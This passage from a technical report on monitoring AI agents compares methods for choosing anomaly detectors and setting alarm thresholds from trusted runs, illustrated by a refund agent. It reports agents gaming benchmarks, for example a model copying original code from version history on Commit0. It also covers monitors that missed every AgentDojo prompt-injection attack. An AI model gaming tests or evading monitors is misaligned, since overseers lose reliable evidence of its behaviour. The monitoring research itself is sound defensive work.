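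| MetaOD, familiar domains | 172 | 134 |
| MetaOD, new domain | 153 | 138 |
| Planted anomalies, three best variants | 169–170 | 142–143 |
| Excess-Mass | 140 | 136 |
| Xie–Beni | 129 | 125 |
| Combined rankings (Borda) | 119 | 125 |
| Model centrality | 64–72 | 95–99 |

SATZilla, MSAD and MetaOD are learned selectors. For the rows marked "new domain", Liu, Lee and Paparrizos trained the selectors without any series from the test domain. All seven learned selectors in the study did worse under this condition, while averaging all the detectors' scores still had 268 wins.

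The new-domain rows are the relevant ones for a retailer with no labeled runs from similar agents. In those rows, SATZilla and MSAD still beat random choice on about two thirds of the series, a better result than any method that picks a single detector without labeled data. MetaOD does about as well as random choice.

Planting anomalies worked best among the methods that pick a detector without labels, but the result depended on what was planted. The twelve variants beat random choice between 128 and 170 times. Changing the speed of part of a series gave 169 or 170 wins. Adding noise to the original series gave only 128, so an operator who planted noise would have done better by choosing at random.

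Half of these variants planted anomalies in the original series and half in a cleaned-up imitation, built from its repeating pattern plus random noise. Using the imitation made no real difference for changes of speed, but it raised wins on planted spikes from 134 to 149, perhaps because the original series already contained unlabeled spikes. A retailer can avoid some of this problem by planting faults only in trusted runs.

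Combining several rankings didn't make up for the weak ones. All six ways of combining them won on fewer than 120 series, far fewer than selection using only the best planted anomalies. Goswami and colleagues had better results with rankings they had chosen using labels, whereas Liu, Lee and Paparrizos combined rankings from the internal metrics in general, including poor ones such as model centrality.

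They also compared every method with the common practice of finding the best detector on each domain's labeled series and using it on that domain's other series. Only four methods had a higher average accuracy: SATZilla, MSAD, ARGOSMART (which copies the best detector from the most similar past series) and the average of all scores. All but the average also use the labeled series. There were 762 labeled series, far more than a new operator would have, so these results don't show that a handful of labels is enough.

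### What changes the ranking of the methods

Selection methods that need no labels depend heavily on the pool of candidate detectors. When Liu, Lee and Paparrizos cut the pool to the ten detectors that had done best in an earlier benchmark, results improved for planted anomalies, internal metrics and score averaging, and most for metrics based on gaps between scores. The best learned selectors got worse because they lost detectors that suit only a few series, which they had used well. An operator would need labels to identify the best ten, but can use trusted runs to remove some useless monitors.

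The best method also depends on the type of anomaly. Averaging all the scores worked best when the anomalies were single points in time, while learned selectors did better on anomalous stretches. Among the methods that pick a detector without labels, using planted anomalies worked best on stretches and Excess-Mass worked best on single points. This would make the choice hard for the retailer, which doesn't know whether the next failure will be one wrong refund or a long run of odd behaviour.

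Averaging part of the pool is a compromise between picking one detector and running them all. Liu, Lee and Paparrizos found that in familiar domains, SATZilla's accuracy stopped improving after its top three detectors. In new domains, it typically needed 11 to 13 detectors to match the average of the whole pool. Operators whose data differ more from the labeled examples can therefore leave out fewer detectors.

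### Why agreement won in one study and lost in the other

Model centrality was among the best methods in Ma and colleagues' study and the worst in the table of time-series results. Neither study tests what caused this discrepancy, but several differences between them could have contributed to it.

The two studies calculate centrality differently. Ma and colleagues average a detector's similarity to every other candidate, while Liu, Lee and Paparrizos average its distance to its nearest few neighbours, which they warn can favour a group of poor detectors that resemble each other. But wins over random choice fell from 72 with three neighbours to 64 with twelve, so this is probably not the main reason.

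The make-up of the pool is a more likely reason. Ma and colleagues' pool included 81 versions of their strongest method, isolation forest, so a detector that agreed with many others was probably a good one. This would also explain why the agreement metrics did almost exactly as well as isolation forest and no better. The time-series pool had only one version of each algorithm, so no good detector had dozens of near-copies that agreed with it.

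The number of anomalies may also matter. Several of the consensus methods, including model centrality, did poorly on series with a single anomaly and clearly better on series with more than one. In a series with thousands of normal points and one anomaly, two detectors can rank the points almost identically but disagree completely about the anomaly. Ma and colleagues' tables had a much higher proportion of outliers, with a median of about 6% and more than 20% in ten of the 39 tables.

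The random baselines seem more alike than their descriptions suggest. Liu, Lee and Paparrizos describe drawing one detector at random for each series, but the best detector for each series beat this baseline on all 308. A single draw per series would almost certainly have picked the best detector at least once, producing a tie. The baseline is therefore probably an average over repeated draws, much like Ma and colleagues'. If so, a blind pick would not beat it on exactly half of the series, because an average is rarely as bad as the worst detectors.

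HITS beat random choice in both studies, but this may not be evidence that choosing a detector by agreement works. Liu, Lee and Paparrizos list HITS among the methods that combine scores, so its 197 wins may come from averaging rather than from picking a good detector.

The makeup of the pool is the most worrying of these explanations for the retailer, because if agreement works mainly when most monitors are good, the retailer has to know that most of its own are good before using agreement to choose one.

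### Series with several variables

In *mTSBench*, Zhou, Brif and Lourentzou (2025) tested three learned selectors, MetaOD, FMMS and Orthus, on 344 series from 19 datasets, each with between 3 and 73 variables. The selectors chose from a pool of 24 detectors. FMMS and Orthus both predict a detector's performance from features of the data.

| Choice of detector | AUROC | VUS-PR |
|---|---|---|
| Best for each series, using labels | 0.811 | 0.524 |
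| Second best for each series, using labels | 0.796 | 0.485 |
| Always PCA | 0.697 | 0.348 |
| Average of all 24 detectors' scores | 0.683 | 0.312 |
| Orthus | 0.672 | 0.333 |
| FMMS | 0.659 | 0.326 |
| Random choice | 0.613 | 0.236 |
| MetaOD | 0.605 | 0.229 |

PCA (principal component analysis) is a simple statistical method that flags points that break the usual relationships between variables. Using it every time beat all three selectors on 9 of the study's 13 accuracy measures. PCA also had the highest average VUS-PR of all 24 detectors, but nobody could have been sure of that before seeing the labels. An operator who knew nothing about PCA could still have averaged all the detectors' scores, which beat every selector on AUROC but not on VUS-PR.

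The selectors were better at making a shortlist than at picking the single best detector. Orthus's top three suggestions included the best detector on about 36% of the series, FMMS's on 26%, and MetaOD's on 13%. Choosing three of the 24 detectors at random would include it 12.5% of the time.

A selector with a decent average could also do very badly on some types of data. Orthus, which led the benchmark, had an AUROC of 0.770 on data from computer systems but only 0.344 on industrial processes, where its picks tended to rank normal points above anomalies and did far worse than a random detector. MetaOD, the worst selector overall, was the best of the three on industrial processes, with 0.792.

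*Anomalies in Multivariate Time Series Benchmarks Are Mostly Univariate* (2026) raises a further doubt about such data. If most of the anomalies are visible in a single variable, the results are weak evidence about anomalies that appear only in the relationship between variables. Late refunds are of the second kind, because only the gap between the delivery and refund dates breaks the policy.

### A newer method with better results

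More recent methods have higher reported scores. *RAMSeS* (Abdelmaksoud, Ding and colleagues, 2026) combines two approaches. One searches for a group of detectors that work well together. The other picks a single detector by testing all of them on several kinds of artificial anomaly, including borderline cases generated by a neural network. The system can repeat the selection as new data arrive.

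On 250 series from a public archive, RAMSeS had an average F1 of 0.83, compared with 0.66 for Goswami and colleagues' method. On data from server machines, the scores were 0.89 and 0.80, and on short recordings from water pumps, both methods scored 0.86. MSAD, one of the strongest methods in the 308-series comparison, scored only 0.07, 0.13 and 0.54 on these three datasets, in that order.

It is unclear how much of this improvement would carry over to other data, because Abdelmaksoud and colleagues chose their system's settings on a fifth of the series from the same three collections. They also don't compare the system with choosing detectors at random or using one detector throughout, which most methods failed to beat in the larger studies. F1 also depends on the alarm threshold, so MSAD's poor scores may be partly due to thresholds rather than its choice of detectors.

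One of the paper's own examples shows how choosing a single detector can fail. In a pump recording, the flow suddenly dropped from 32 to 3.2 litres a minute. Different parts of the system had selected three different detectors, and the combined ranking put a version of the local outlier factor first. That detector missed the failure, with an F1 of 0.52. The group of four detectors that included it had an F1 of 0.87.

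### What a benchmark average rewards

All these studies average results over very different datasets, and Röchner and colleagues argue that such averages can mislead. To show this, they invented a deliberately crude detector called Quantiles. For each column, it finds the range of values in normal training data, leaving out the lowest and highest 5%. It then scores a case by the share of its values that fall outside their column's range.

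Quantiles ranked second of five detectors on the 57-dataset benchmark mentioned earlier, slightly ahead of three established or more sophisticated methods, though the differences were not statistically significant. Yet it can't detect an anomaly in the middle of a ring of normal points, because each of the anomaly's coordinates is ordinary on its own. A high average on this benchmark may therefore mostly show that a detector detects extreme values.

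The same problem affects tests of selection methods. Suppose 30 of 40 datasets contain extreme values and 10 contain subtle combinations. A selector that always picks a detector for extreme values could look excellent on average and be useless on the other 10. Röchner and colleagues compare this to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within groups disappears or reverses in the pooled data. They therefore want researchers to compare methods within groups of similar applications.

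Broad collections do have an advantage, because they make it harder for a method's developers to report only the datasets on which it does well. Röchner and colleagues accept this, but argue that being best on a whole collection isn't evidence of progress on any particular application. They also judge, citing Ma and colleagues, that existing selection methods bring limited benefit.

The retailer could add Quantiles to its pool with almost no extra work. It would record the usual ranges of step counts, refund amounts, response times and similar numbers in its trusted runs, then score each new run by how many of its numbers fall outside those ranges. Like step count, this would be a useful baseline for more complicated monitors to beat.

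### How far the results carry over to agents

None of these benchmarks contains agent runs, and there seems to be no published test of a selection method on agent runs. Research on agents has instead used labels to compare detectors. Liu and colleagues, for example, treat detecting anomalous runs as a supervised task. Advani reports that isolation forest and another standard unsupervised detector miss differences of meaning in agent runs, but this doesn't show whether someone without labels could have known which detector to avoid.

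The benchmarks' relevance depends on what the retailer's monitors measure. A CloudWatch monitor that tracks refunds per hour or tokens per session works on an ordinary time series, so the time-series results should apply fairly well. If each run becomes a row of numbers, such as the number of calls to each tool, the data resemble Ma and colleagues' tables. The benchmarks are least informative about monitors that read the conversation or follow the order of tool calls. Abdelmaksoud and colleagues note that they have not tested their system on categories or sequences of events, and agent runs consist largely of both.

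Serious agent failures are also likely to be rarer than the anomalies in the benchmarks. Only one of Ma and colleagues' 39 tables had fewer than 1% outliers. It isn't obvious whether rarer anomalies make selection harder or easier. Agreement metrics did better with more anomalies, but MetaOD and FMMS did better on mTSBench when anomalies made up less than 3% of a series than when they made up more than 10%. Neither result is much evidence of how selection methods would perform if one run in 10,000 failed.

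The largest difference may be that agent monitoring has no equivalent of isolation forest or PCA, a detector that takes little compute and has a long record of doing well on average. Step count is the obvious candidate. In Naagarajan and Streif's comparison of seven monitors, its AUROC was about 0.09 higher than that of a randomly chosen monitor would be on average. But on the retail tasks alone, it was slightly below the average of the five monitors with separate figures. The comparison is also a single experiment with one main agent, which isn't enough to establish step count as a default.

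Researchers could run the missing test with existing methods. They could take labeled runs from many different agents, hide the labels, and compare each selection method with a random monitor, with step count and with the average of all scores. The benchmarks above suggest reporting the worst results as well as the average results.

Such a test should also include agents that change. *LumiMAS* (2025), a framework for monitoring multi-agent systems, reports that after a change to an agent, its anomaly detector still caught 90% of anomalies but raised false alarms on 27% of normal runs. A monitor that suits an agent now may be a poor choice after an update, but most of the benchmarks test each choice only once, on fixed data.

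## Setting the alarm threshold from trusted runs

The retailer has to decide how high a score must be to raise an alarm, whichever monitor it picks. It can use trusted runs to control the rate of false alarms, but not to estimate how many failures a threshold will catch.

### The quantile rule and the conformal p-value

The simplest method is the quantile rule, which Naagarajan and Streif use. An operator who can accept false alarms on a share $\alpha$ of good runs sets the threshold so that a share $\alpha$ of the trusted runs exceed it.

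With few trusted runs, this rule can set the threshold too low. Suppose the retailer has 20 trusted runs and puts the threshold at the second-highest score, so that one run in 20, or 5%, exceeds it. When a new good run is ranked with those 20, it is equally likely to take any of the 21 places, so its chance of exceeding the threshold is 2 in 21, or 9.5%.

The conformal p-value corrects for this. For a new run with score $s$ and $n$ trusted runs, it is

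$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of trusted scores} \ge s}{n+1}.$$

The operator raises an alarm when $p \le \alpha$. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) explains that a good run then has at most an $\alpha$ chance of raising an alarm, whatever method produced the scores. In the example, with $\alpha$ set to 5%, a run that scores higher than all 20 trusted runs has $p = 1/21 = 0.048$ and raises an alarm, while a run that scores higher than only 19 of them has $p = 2/21 = 0.095$ and does not.

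The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the trusted runs and the new good run is equally likely. This holds if they are all independent draws from the same source. It fails if the operator also fitted the monitor on those trusted runs, so Bates and colleagues fit it on some of the normal data and compute p-values from the rest.

### How many trusted runs a threshold needs

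With $n$ trusted runs, the smallest possible p-value is $1/(n+1)$. Naagarajan and Streif's main experiment used 64 trusted runs, which makes the smallest p-value 1/65, or about 1.5%, so no run can raise an alarm at a 1% false-alarm rate, however high it scores. With 99 trusted runs, the smallest p-value is exactly 1%, and a run raises an alarm if it scores higher than all of them.

Going back to the quantile rule doesn't help an operator with 64 trusted runs. A new good run scores above all of them one time in 65, so any threshold at or below the highest trusted score gives an average false-alarm rate of at least 1.5%. The 64 runs are enough for a 5% limit, which the operator can meet by raising an alarm only when at most two trusted runs score at least as high as the new run.

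The guarantee is also only an average over all the sets of trusted runs an operator might have collected, which Bates and colleagues point out may not satisfy someone who has just one set. If scores have no ties, the actual false-alarm rate for one set follows a Beta$(\ell,\, n+1-\ell)$ distribution, where $\ell$ is $(n+1)\alpha$ rounded down. With 99 trusted runs and a 1% limit, the actual rate has a 14% chance of being above 2% and a 5% chance of being above 3%.

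Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, asks for 95% confidence that the actual rate is within the limit, which takes at least $\log 0.05 / \log(1-\alpha)$ trusted runs. The table compares this with the number needed for the average guarantee.

| Limit on false alarms | Trusted runs, average guarantee | Trusted runs, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
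| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |

The runs have to be independent, so ten attempts at one test task don't count as ten independent runs. One of Gao's tests used an agent that operates business software in a browser. Grouping its runs by type of task left only 23 independent normal cases, which was too few even for a 10% limit, so Gao set no threshold.

Fitting a monitor takes far fewer runs than setting its threshold. When Naagarajan and Streif cut the trusted set in their early batch from 21 runs to 5, the AUROC of activation distance stayed between 0.81 and 0.84. On mathematics problems, going from about 10 trusted runs to 50 added less than 0.01 to the AUROC. But a threshold set on five runs can't support a false-alarm rate below 1 in 6. A retailer with 100 trusted runs might therefore fit the monitor on 20 and keep 80 for the threshold.

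More trusted runs don't help if the monitor has too few distinct scores. *PrefixGuard* (2026) describes a monitor that warns of failure while an agent is still working, and part of the evaluation reduces the monitor's output to a few risk levels. With a 10% limit on false alarms, 25 of 48 trained versions never raised an alarm in testing. Too many successful runs had reached the highest risk level, so the threshold had to be set above that level to stay within the limit. The same approach worked well on τ²-bench, where one setting had a false-alarm rate of 8.8% and a recall of 84%.

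### Long runs and the highest-scoring step

Many monitors score every step and raise an alarm if any score exceeds the threshold. If the operator sets the threshold so that 5% of normal steps exceed it, more than 5% of normal runs will trigger an alarm. Gao calculates that the false alarm rate would be 40% for runs of ten steps and 64% for runs of twenty, assuming the steps are independent. Steps in the same run usually resemble each other, so the real increase is probably smaller.

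The operator can avoid this by taking the highest step score in each trusted run and computing the p-value from those maxima, so that the limit applies to whole runs. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) does this for robots.

Long runs still cause a disproportionate share of the false alarms. Suppose each normal step has an independent 1% chance of exceeding the threshold, 90% of the retailer's good runs have 5 steps, and the other 10% have 40. The short runs raise a false alarm 4.9% of the time and the long ones 33% of the time. The overall rate is 7.7%, and the long runs cause about 43% of the false alarms. Customers with orders in twelve parcels would repeatedly end up in the review queue.

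The retailer could set separate thresholds for short and long runs, but each group would need its own 99 trusted runs for a 1% limit. The retailer would also have to wait until a run ended to know which threshold to use. It could instead vary the threshold from step to step, based on how successful runs score at each point, as *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) does for robots. This helps if scores normally rise late in a run, but a long run still has more chances to cross the threshold.

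### Extreme-value thresholds for rarer alarms

An operator who can accept only one false alarm in 10,000 good runs would need 9,999 trusted runs to use conformal p-values. Extreme-value theory makes up for missing data with an assumption about how quickly very high scores become rare. For most common distributions, the amounts by which scores exceed a high level approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution with scale $\sigma$ and shape $\gamma$. A larger $\gamma$ means that extreme scores are more common.

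Siffer, Fouque and colleagues (2017), in *Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory*, turn this into a threshold in four steps:

1. They collect about 1,000 scores and choose a level $t$ that 2% of them exceed.
2. They record how far each of the $N_t$ highest scores lies above $t$.
3. They estimate $\sigma$ and $\gamma$ from these excesses.
4. For a target rate $q$ and $n$ scores in total, they set the threshold at

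$$z_q = t + \frac{\sigma}{\gamma}\left[\left(\frac{qn}{N_t}\right)^{-\gamma} - 1\right].$$

Suppose the retailer has 1,000 scores, 20 of which exceed $t = 3$, and estimates $\sigma = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.1$. The threshold for one false alarm in 1,000 is 4.7, and for one in 10,000 it is 6.5. The one-in-10,000 threshold would be 9.5 if $\gamma$ were 0.3, and about 5.6 if $\gamma$ were close to 0. Twenty excesses aren't enough to tell these values of $\gamma$ apart reliably, so the threshold for very rare alarms is partly a guess.

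With 64 trusted runs, only one run would be in the top 2%. *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (2026) requires at least 30 scores in that top 2%, so at least 1,500 scores in total. The retailer could reach that number with unlabeled runs, as Siffer and colleagues do, but any failures among them would tend to raise the threshold.

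There is also little evidence on how well this method works for the rarest alarms, where operators would most want it. *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* (2026) notes that extreme-value thresholds can in principle target alarm rates below one in $N$, where $N$ is the number of normal scores, but doesn't test them at those rates. Siffer and colleagues tested their method on simulated bell-curve data with a target of one in 1,000, and the threshold came close to the correct value as data accumulated. Agent scores may not follow such a simple distribution. The method also assumes that scores are independent and come from an unchanging distribution, so new runs must still resemble old ones.

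### Alerts from 10,000 runs a day

Even a correct false-alarm rate can produce more alerts than anyone can read. If a monitor has recall $r$ and false-alarm rate $\varepsilon$, and a share $\pi$ of runs are failures, its precision is

$$\frac{r\pi}{r\pi + \varepsilon(1-\pi)}.$$

The combined monitor of Naagarajan and Streif has a recall of about 63% at a 10% false-alarm rate. At a 5% rate, its recall is 57.6%. The table shows what this means for a retailer with 10,000 runs a day at three base rates.

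| False-alarm rate | Base rate | Failures caught per day | False alarms per day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 316 of 500 | 950 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 1% | 63 of 100 | 990 | 0.06 |
| 10% | 0.1% | 6 of 10 | 999 | 0.006 |
| 5% | 5% | 288 of 500 | 475 | 0.38 |
| 5% | 1% | 58 of 100 | 495 | 0.10 |
| 5% | 0.1% | 6 of 10 | 500 | 0.01 |

The number of false alarms barely changes with the base rate, so the retailer can predict its workload without knowing how often the agent fails. At a 1% base rate, moving from the 10% threshold to the 5% one results in 495 fewer false alarms a day and about six more missed failures.

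Naagarajan and Streif advise setting the threshold according to how many alerts staff can handle. Experts in the study described earlier needed 14 minutes to review a short run. At that rate, 1,053 alerts would take 246 hours, a day's work for about 31 full-time reviewers. Two reviewers could read 68 runs a day. To stay within that limit, the retailer needs a false-alarm rate below 0.7%, which requires about 150 trusted runs to set the threshold.

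It is unclear how many failures such a strict threshold would catch. The recall figures above come from the early batch, which had only 21 trusted runs, so the highest one or two trusted scores largely determined the 5% threshold. A monitor with a high AUROC can also have very poor recall at a low false-alarm rate. Gao tested an activation monitor on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the results of an agent's tool calls. The monitor had an AUROC of 0.92, but with a threshold set for 5% false alarms it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the attack.

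An operator who cares more about wasted reviews can limit the share of alarms that are false, known as the false discovery rate. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does this for a batch of $m$ runs. The operator sorts the p-values from lowest to highest, finds the largest $k$ where the $k$-th value is at most $k\alpha/m$, and raises an alarm on the first $k$ runs. Bates and colleagues prove that, on average, at most a fraction $\alpha$ of these alarms are false, even though all the p-values depend on the same trusted runs.

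Suppose the retailer is willing to have half of its alarms be false. With 99 trusted runs, the smallest p-value is 0.01, so at least 200 of the day's 10,000 runs would have to score above every trusted run before the procedure raised any alarm. About 100 good runs would score that high by chance, which is half of 200. With 999 trusted runs, only 20 runs would have to score above every trusted run.

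### Failures hidden among the trusted runs

Some trusted runs may be failures that nobody noticed. Suppose one of the retailer's 99 trusted runs is a double refund with the highest score. With a 1% limit, another double refund would raise an alarm only if it scored higher than that one.

Hidden failures in the trusted runs usually make alarms too rare. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) proves this for cases where hidden outliers tend to score higher than normal data, and measures the effect on tabular and image data. On six image datasets with the false-alarm rate limited to 1%, the measured rate was 0.8% when 1% of the reference set were outliers, and 0.4% when 5% were. In the second case, the detector would have caught about twice as many outliers with a clean reference set.

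Deleting the highest-scoring trusted runs without checking them also removes good runs that happen to look unusual. When Bashari and colleagues deleted the top 5% this way, the false-alarm rate rose to 3.6%. When they instead checked the 50 highest-scoring cases by hand and removed only the real outliers, the rate stayed at 0.8% and the detector caught 79% more outliers than with the uncleaned set. Checking 50 random cases and using only the normal ones caught nothing, because 50 cases are too few to support a 1% limit on false alarms.

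If hidden failures score lower than good runs, the threshold can flag more good runs than intended. For example, if the monitor flagged runs with too many steps and 20% of the trusted runs were failures that ended after one step, a threshold set to flag 5% of the trusted runs would flag 6.25% of the good ones.

Naagarajan and Streif added failures to their 21 trusted runs until the failures made up 30% of the set. The AUROC hardly changed for activation distance (0.842 to 0.849) but fell from 0.857 to 0.753 for text distance. They explain that most steps in a failed run are still normal, so the failures barely change the average activations. The text monitor has only one vector per run, so each failure's unusual wording directly affects the average.

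Activation distance still ranked runs well in these figures, but its threshold might not work. If 30% of the trusted runs were failures and they all scored above the good ones, a threshold set to flag the top 10% of trusted runs would fall among the failures' scores. Only about a third of new failures of the same kind would then exceed it.

### When new runs differ from the trusted ones

If the trusted runs are mostly simple refunds, complicated refunds may trigger many more false alarms than the limit allows, and adding more simple refunds won't fix this.

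*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) shows how large the error can be. It describes a guardrail that compares texts to catch unsafe agent behaviour. The guardrail's threshold flagged none of 192 harmless replies from either of two models. On new request templates and source formats, the same threshold flagged 7.8% of the first model's harmless replies and 35.9% of the second's. Raising the threshold to that level had also cut the number of real problems caught for the first model from 11 of 19 to 1.

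Confidence limits don't protect against this kind of change. On AgentDojo, Gao set the activation monitor's threshold using 100 independent normal cases, with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate was below 9%. On the test tasks, the rate was 18.7%. Gao calculates that chance alone would produce a result this bad less than 0.2% of the time, so the test tasks must have differed from those used to set the threshold.

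Changes to the agent cause the same problem. A new prompt might make it write longer replies, and a new tool adds calls that appear in no trusted run. Naagarajan and Streif tested a mild change by making the airline agent's choice of words more random. With the old trusted runs, AUROC fell from 0.818 to 0.793, and with new ones it recovered to 0.814. They did not measure the effect on the false-alarm rate, which can change a lot even if AUROC doesn't. For example, if an update raises every run's score by the same amount, the ranking stays the same but many more good runs exceed the old threshold.

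A new model is a bigger change, because a reference built for one agent doesn't work for another. Activations from two models often don't have the same number of values. The evidence on moving between domains is mixed. In Naagarajan and Streif's early batch, performance collapsed when they moved between airline and retail tasks, but it held up well in the main experiment. They attribute the collapse to having only five trusted retail runs, but still recommend periodic rechecks.

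After an agent update, the retailer can check the threshold by scoring new trusted runs before adding them to the reference set. With a 5% limit on false alarms, it should expect two or three alarms in the first 50 runs. If there are eight, the old threshold probably no longer fits, and the retailer should set a new one from runs of the updated agent.

Automatic updates save work but, like AWS's rolling baselines, can hide a slow change, such as an agent becoming more generous with refunds. Siffer and colleagues handle drifting data by subtracting a moving average of recent normal values before applying the threshold, but that average would shift with the agent's behaviour. The method in the spacecraft study limits each change in the threshold to 5%, but ten increases of that size would still raise it by 63%. The retailer should therefore keep the trusted runs from launch and compare new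 runs with both those and recent ones.

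## Using human review and the first confirmed failures

Comparing recent runs with those from launch can show that an agent's behaviour has changed, but someone has to read some of the runs to decide whether the change is bad. Reviewers also produce labels as they read, and these can be used to compare monitors directly. Because each run takes a reviewer several minutes, the main decision is which runs to read.

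### A reading list of distinctive actions

An operator can use the Hodoscope tool, mentioned earlier, to choose what to read. The groups of runs it compares might be different models on the same tasks or one agent before and after an update. It works in five steps:

1. It splits each run into actions, each consisting of a tool call and its result.
2. A language model summarises each action in two short lines, one on what the agent did and one on why. It leaves out the names of files and libraries, so that the same kind of action in two projects gets almost the same summary.
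3. An embedding model turns each summary into a vector, and a technique called t-SNE places the vectors on a two-dimensional map, with similar actions close together.
4. The tool estimates how densely each group's actions fill each part of the map and compares the groups.
5. It ranks the actions for a person to read.

With $K$ groups, and $\hat f_g(p)$ for the density of group $g$ at point $p$, the comparison in the fourth step is

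$$\Delta_g(p) = \hat f_g(p) - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{g' \ne g}\hat f_{g'}(p).$$

Suppose the retailer compares July, August and September, and one part of the map contains refunds the agent issued without reading the returns policy. If the densities there are 0.02, 0.04 and 0.12, the difference for September is 0.12 − 0.03 = 0.09.

Ranking by this difference alone could give the reviewer dozens of nearly identical actions. After the first pick, the tool therefore scores each remaining action $i$ as

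$$w(\Delta_g(x_i)) \cdot \min_{j \in S}\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert,$$

where $S$ is the set of actions already on the list and the weight $w$ rises from 0 to 1 with the density difference. An action comes early in the list if it is typical of this group but not of the others, and if it is far from everything the reviewer has already seen.

The summaries limit what a reviewer can find this way. A late refund and a proper one would both become something like "issued a refund", so they would appear in the same place on the map. The retailer might notice that refunds had become more common, but to separate the late ones it would have to instruct the summarising model to include dates.

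### The first hit in three collections of runs

The tool's developers used it to find an unknown flaw in Commit0, a benchmark in which agents rewrite a software project's missing code. One cluster of actions was unusually common for MiniMax-M2.5. The model had been looking through the project's version history and copying the original code. After the benchmark's maintainers removed the history, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models each lost about 12.5 percentage points.

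A language-model judge might have missed this. When the developers showed Claude Opus 4.6 a similar action from another benchmark, it called the action "a routine investigation step". It identified the problem only after they told it about the trick.

They also measured how much reading it takes to find the first confirmed misbehaviour in each of three collections. The table shows its average position in the reading list.

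| Collection | Share of actions that misbehave | Hodoscope | Random order | HDBSCAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit0, MiniMax-M2.5 | 17.3% | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| ImpossibleBench, GPT-5 | 1.1% | 4 | 91 | 20 |
| SWE-bench, iQuest-Coder | 3.3% | 3 | 29 | 87 |

The reviewer reaches the first case within about four actions, 6 to 23 times sooner than by reading in random order. However, that count includes only actions from the group that misbehaved. A reviewer who didn't know which of Commit0's 15 models to suspect might have to start reading 15 separate lists.

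The reduction in review effort also depends on a good comparison group. When the developers ranked actions only by how common they were within the suspect group, the average position of the first hit on ImpossibleBench went from 4 to 62. The choice of language model mattered much less. When cheaper 2024 models produced the summaries and vectors, the first hit still came at position 2 to 4. With the default models, processing 11,855 actions cost about $35.

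The tool is better at finding a new kind of failure than at collecting many examples of it. On ImpossibleBench and SWE-bench, the first 20 actions on the list included only one or two confirmed cases on average, partly because the ranking is designed to move on to other kinds of behaviour.

HDBSCAN, in the last column, is a standard algorithm that finds dense clusters and identifies points that don't belong to any. The developers applied it to the other groups' actions, then ranked the suspect group's actions by how poorly they fitted those clusters. The algorithm needs a minimum cluster size, and they used the labels to find the best one for each collection (128, 256 and 2). An operator without labels would have had to guess. Even with the best sizes, HDBSCAN did worse than Hodoscope on all three collections, and much worse than random order on SWE-bench. The developers think it struggles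 because it can't distinguish an action that is merely odd from one that belongs to a tight cluster found only in the suspect group.

### Agreeing on what counts as a failure

Reviewers need a shared definition of failure before their labels can be used to compare monitors. *CAVEAT* (2026) describes a review of 200 runs in which agents shopped online. One researcher first read some runs without fixed categories, noting where the agent departed from the customer's request. The same researcher then labeled all 200 runs using a list of specific questions, such as whether the agent had added a priority the customer never mentioned or had forgotten an important fact when it placed the order. A second researcher checked the labels, and the two settled disagreements by discussion. Software extracted anything that could be read from the action log, such as which products the agent had looked at.

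The retailer could do the same, with software checking refund amounts and dates while reviewers judge whether the agent misled a customer. Having two people label some of the runs independently would also help. If they disagree on one run in ten, a difference of a few failures between two monitors may be due more to how reviewers labeled the runs than to how well the monitors work.

### Comparing monitors with one batch of reading

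Suppose the retailer wants to compare the loop monitor, the access monitor and text distance on one day's 10,000 runs. Its reviewers read the 20 highest-scoring runs from each monitor and another 100 chosen at random. If eight runs appear in two of the top-20 lists, the reviewers have 152 different runs to read, which takes about 35 hours at 14 minutes each. They should get the runs in mixed order and without scores, because knowing that a monitor flagged a run could affect their judgment.

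The table shows invented results. The three lists contain 12 different failures, four of which appear in two lists.

| Monitor | Failures in its top 20 | Precision | Share of the 12 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop monitor | 8 | 40% | 67% |
| Access monitor | 5 | 25% | 42% |
| Text distance | 3 | 15% | 25% |

The top-20 lists give each monitor's precision for that day at 20 alarms. The last column can overstate recall because it omits failures outside every top-20 list. To estimate recall, the retailer needs the random sample. Suppose two of the 100 runs in that sample are failures, and neither is in any top-20 list. That rate suggests about 200 failures among the day's 10,000 runs, so the loop monitor's recall would be about 4%, not 67%. This estimate is rough, because the 95% confidence interval for the base rate runs from 0.6% to 7%, which puts the loop monitor's recall between about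 1% and 15%.

The retailer can tell which monitor did better without knowing the total number of failures, because that total is the same for all three. The loop monitor's recall at 20 alarms is 8/5 = 1.6 times the access monitor's, whatever the base rate. Runs that appear in two monitors' lists add equally to both counts, so reviewers can skip them if they only want to know which of the two is ahead.

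The random sample is still worth the time because it turned up two failures that the whole pool missed, which the top-20 lists could not have done.

### Reading suspicious runs more often

When failures are rare, a random sample is mostly good runs. Reviewers can sample high-scoring runs at a higher rate and still get an unbiased estimate of the base rate, as long as they weight each reviewed run by the number of runs it represents.

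For example, the retailer could divide the day's runs into the 1,000 with the highest average scores and the other 9,000, then read 100 at random from each group. Each run read from the high-scoring group represents 10 runs, and each one from the other group represents 90. If the reviewers find ten failures in the first group and one in the second, the estimated total is 10 × 10 + 1 × 90 = 190 failures, a base rate of 1.9%. Without these weights, the estimate would be 11 / 200 = 5.5%.

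Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, develop a more refined version for measuring how often a classifier is wrong. They divide the cases into groups, label a number from each group in proportion to its size, and favour suspicious cases within each group. Their estimate of the error rate is

$$\sum_j w_j\,\frac{1}{n_j}\sum_{k=1}^{n_j} z_{jk}\,\frac{p_j(x_{jk})}{q_j(x_{jk})}.$$

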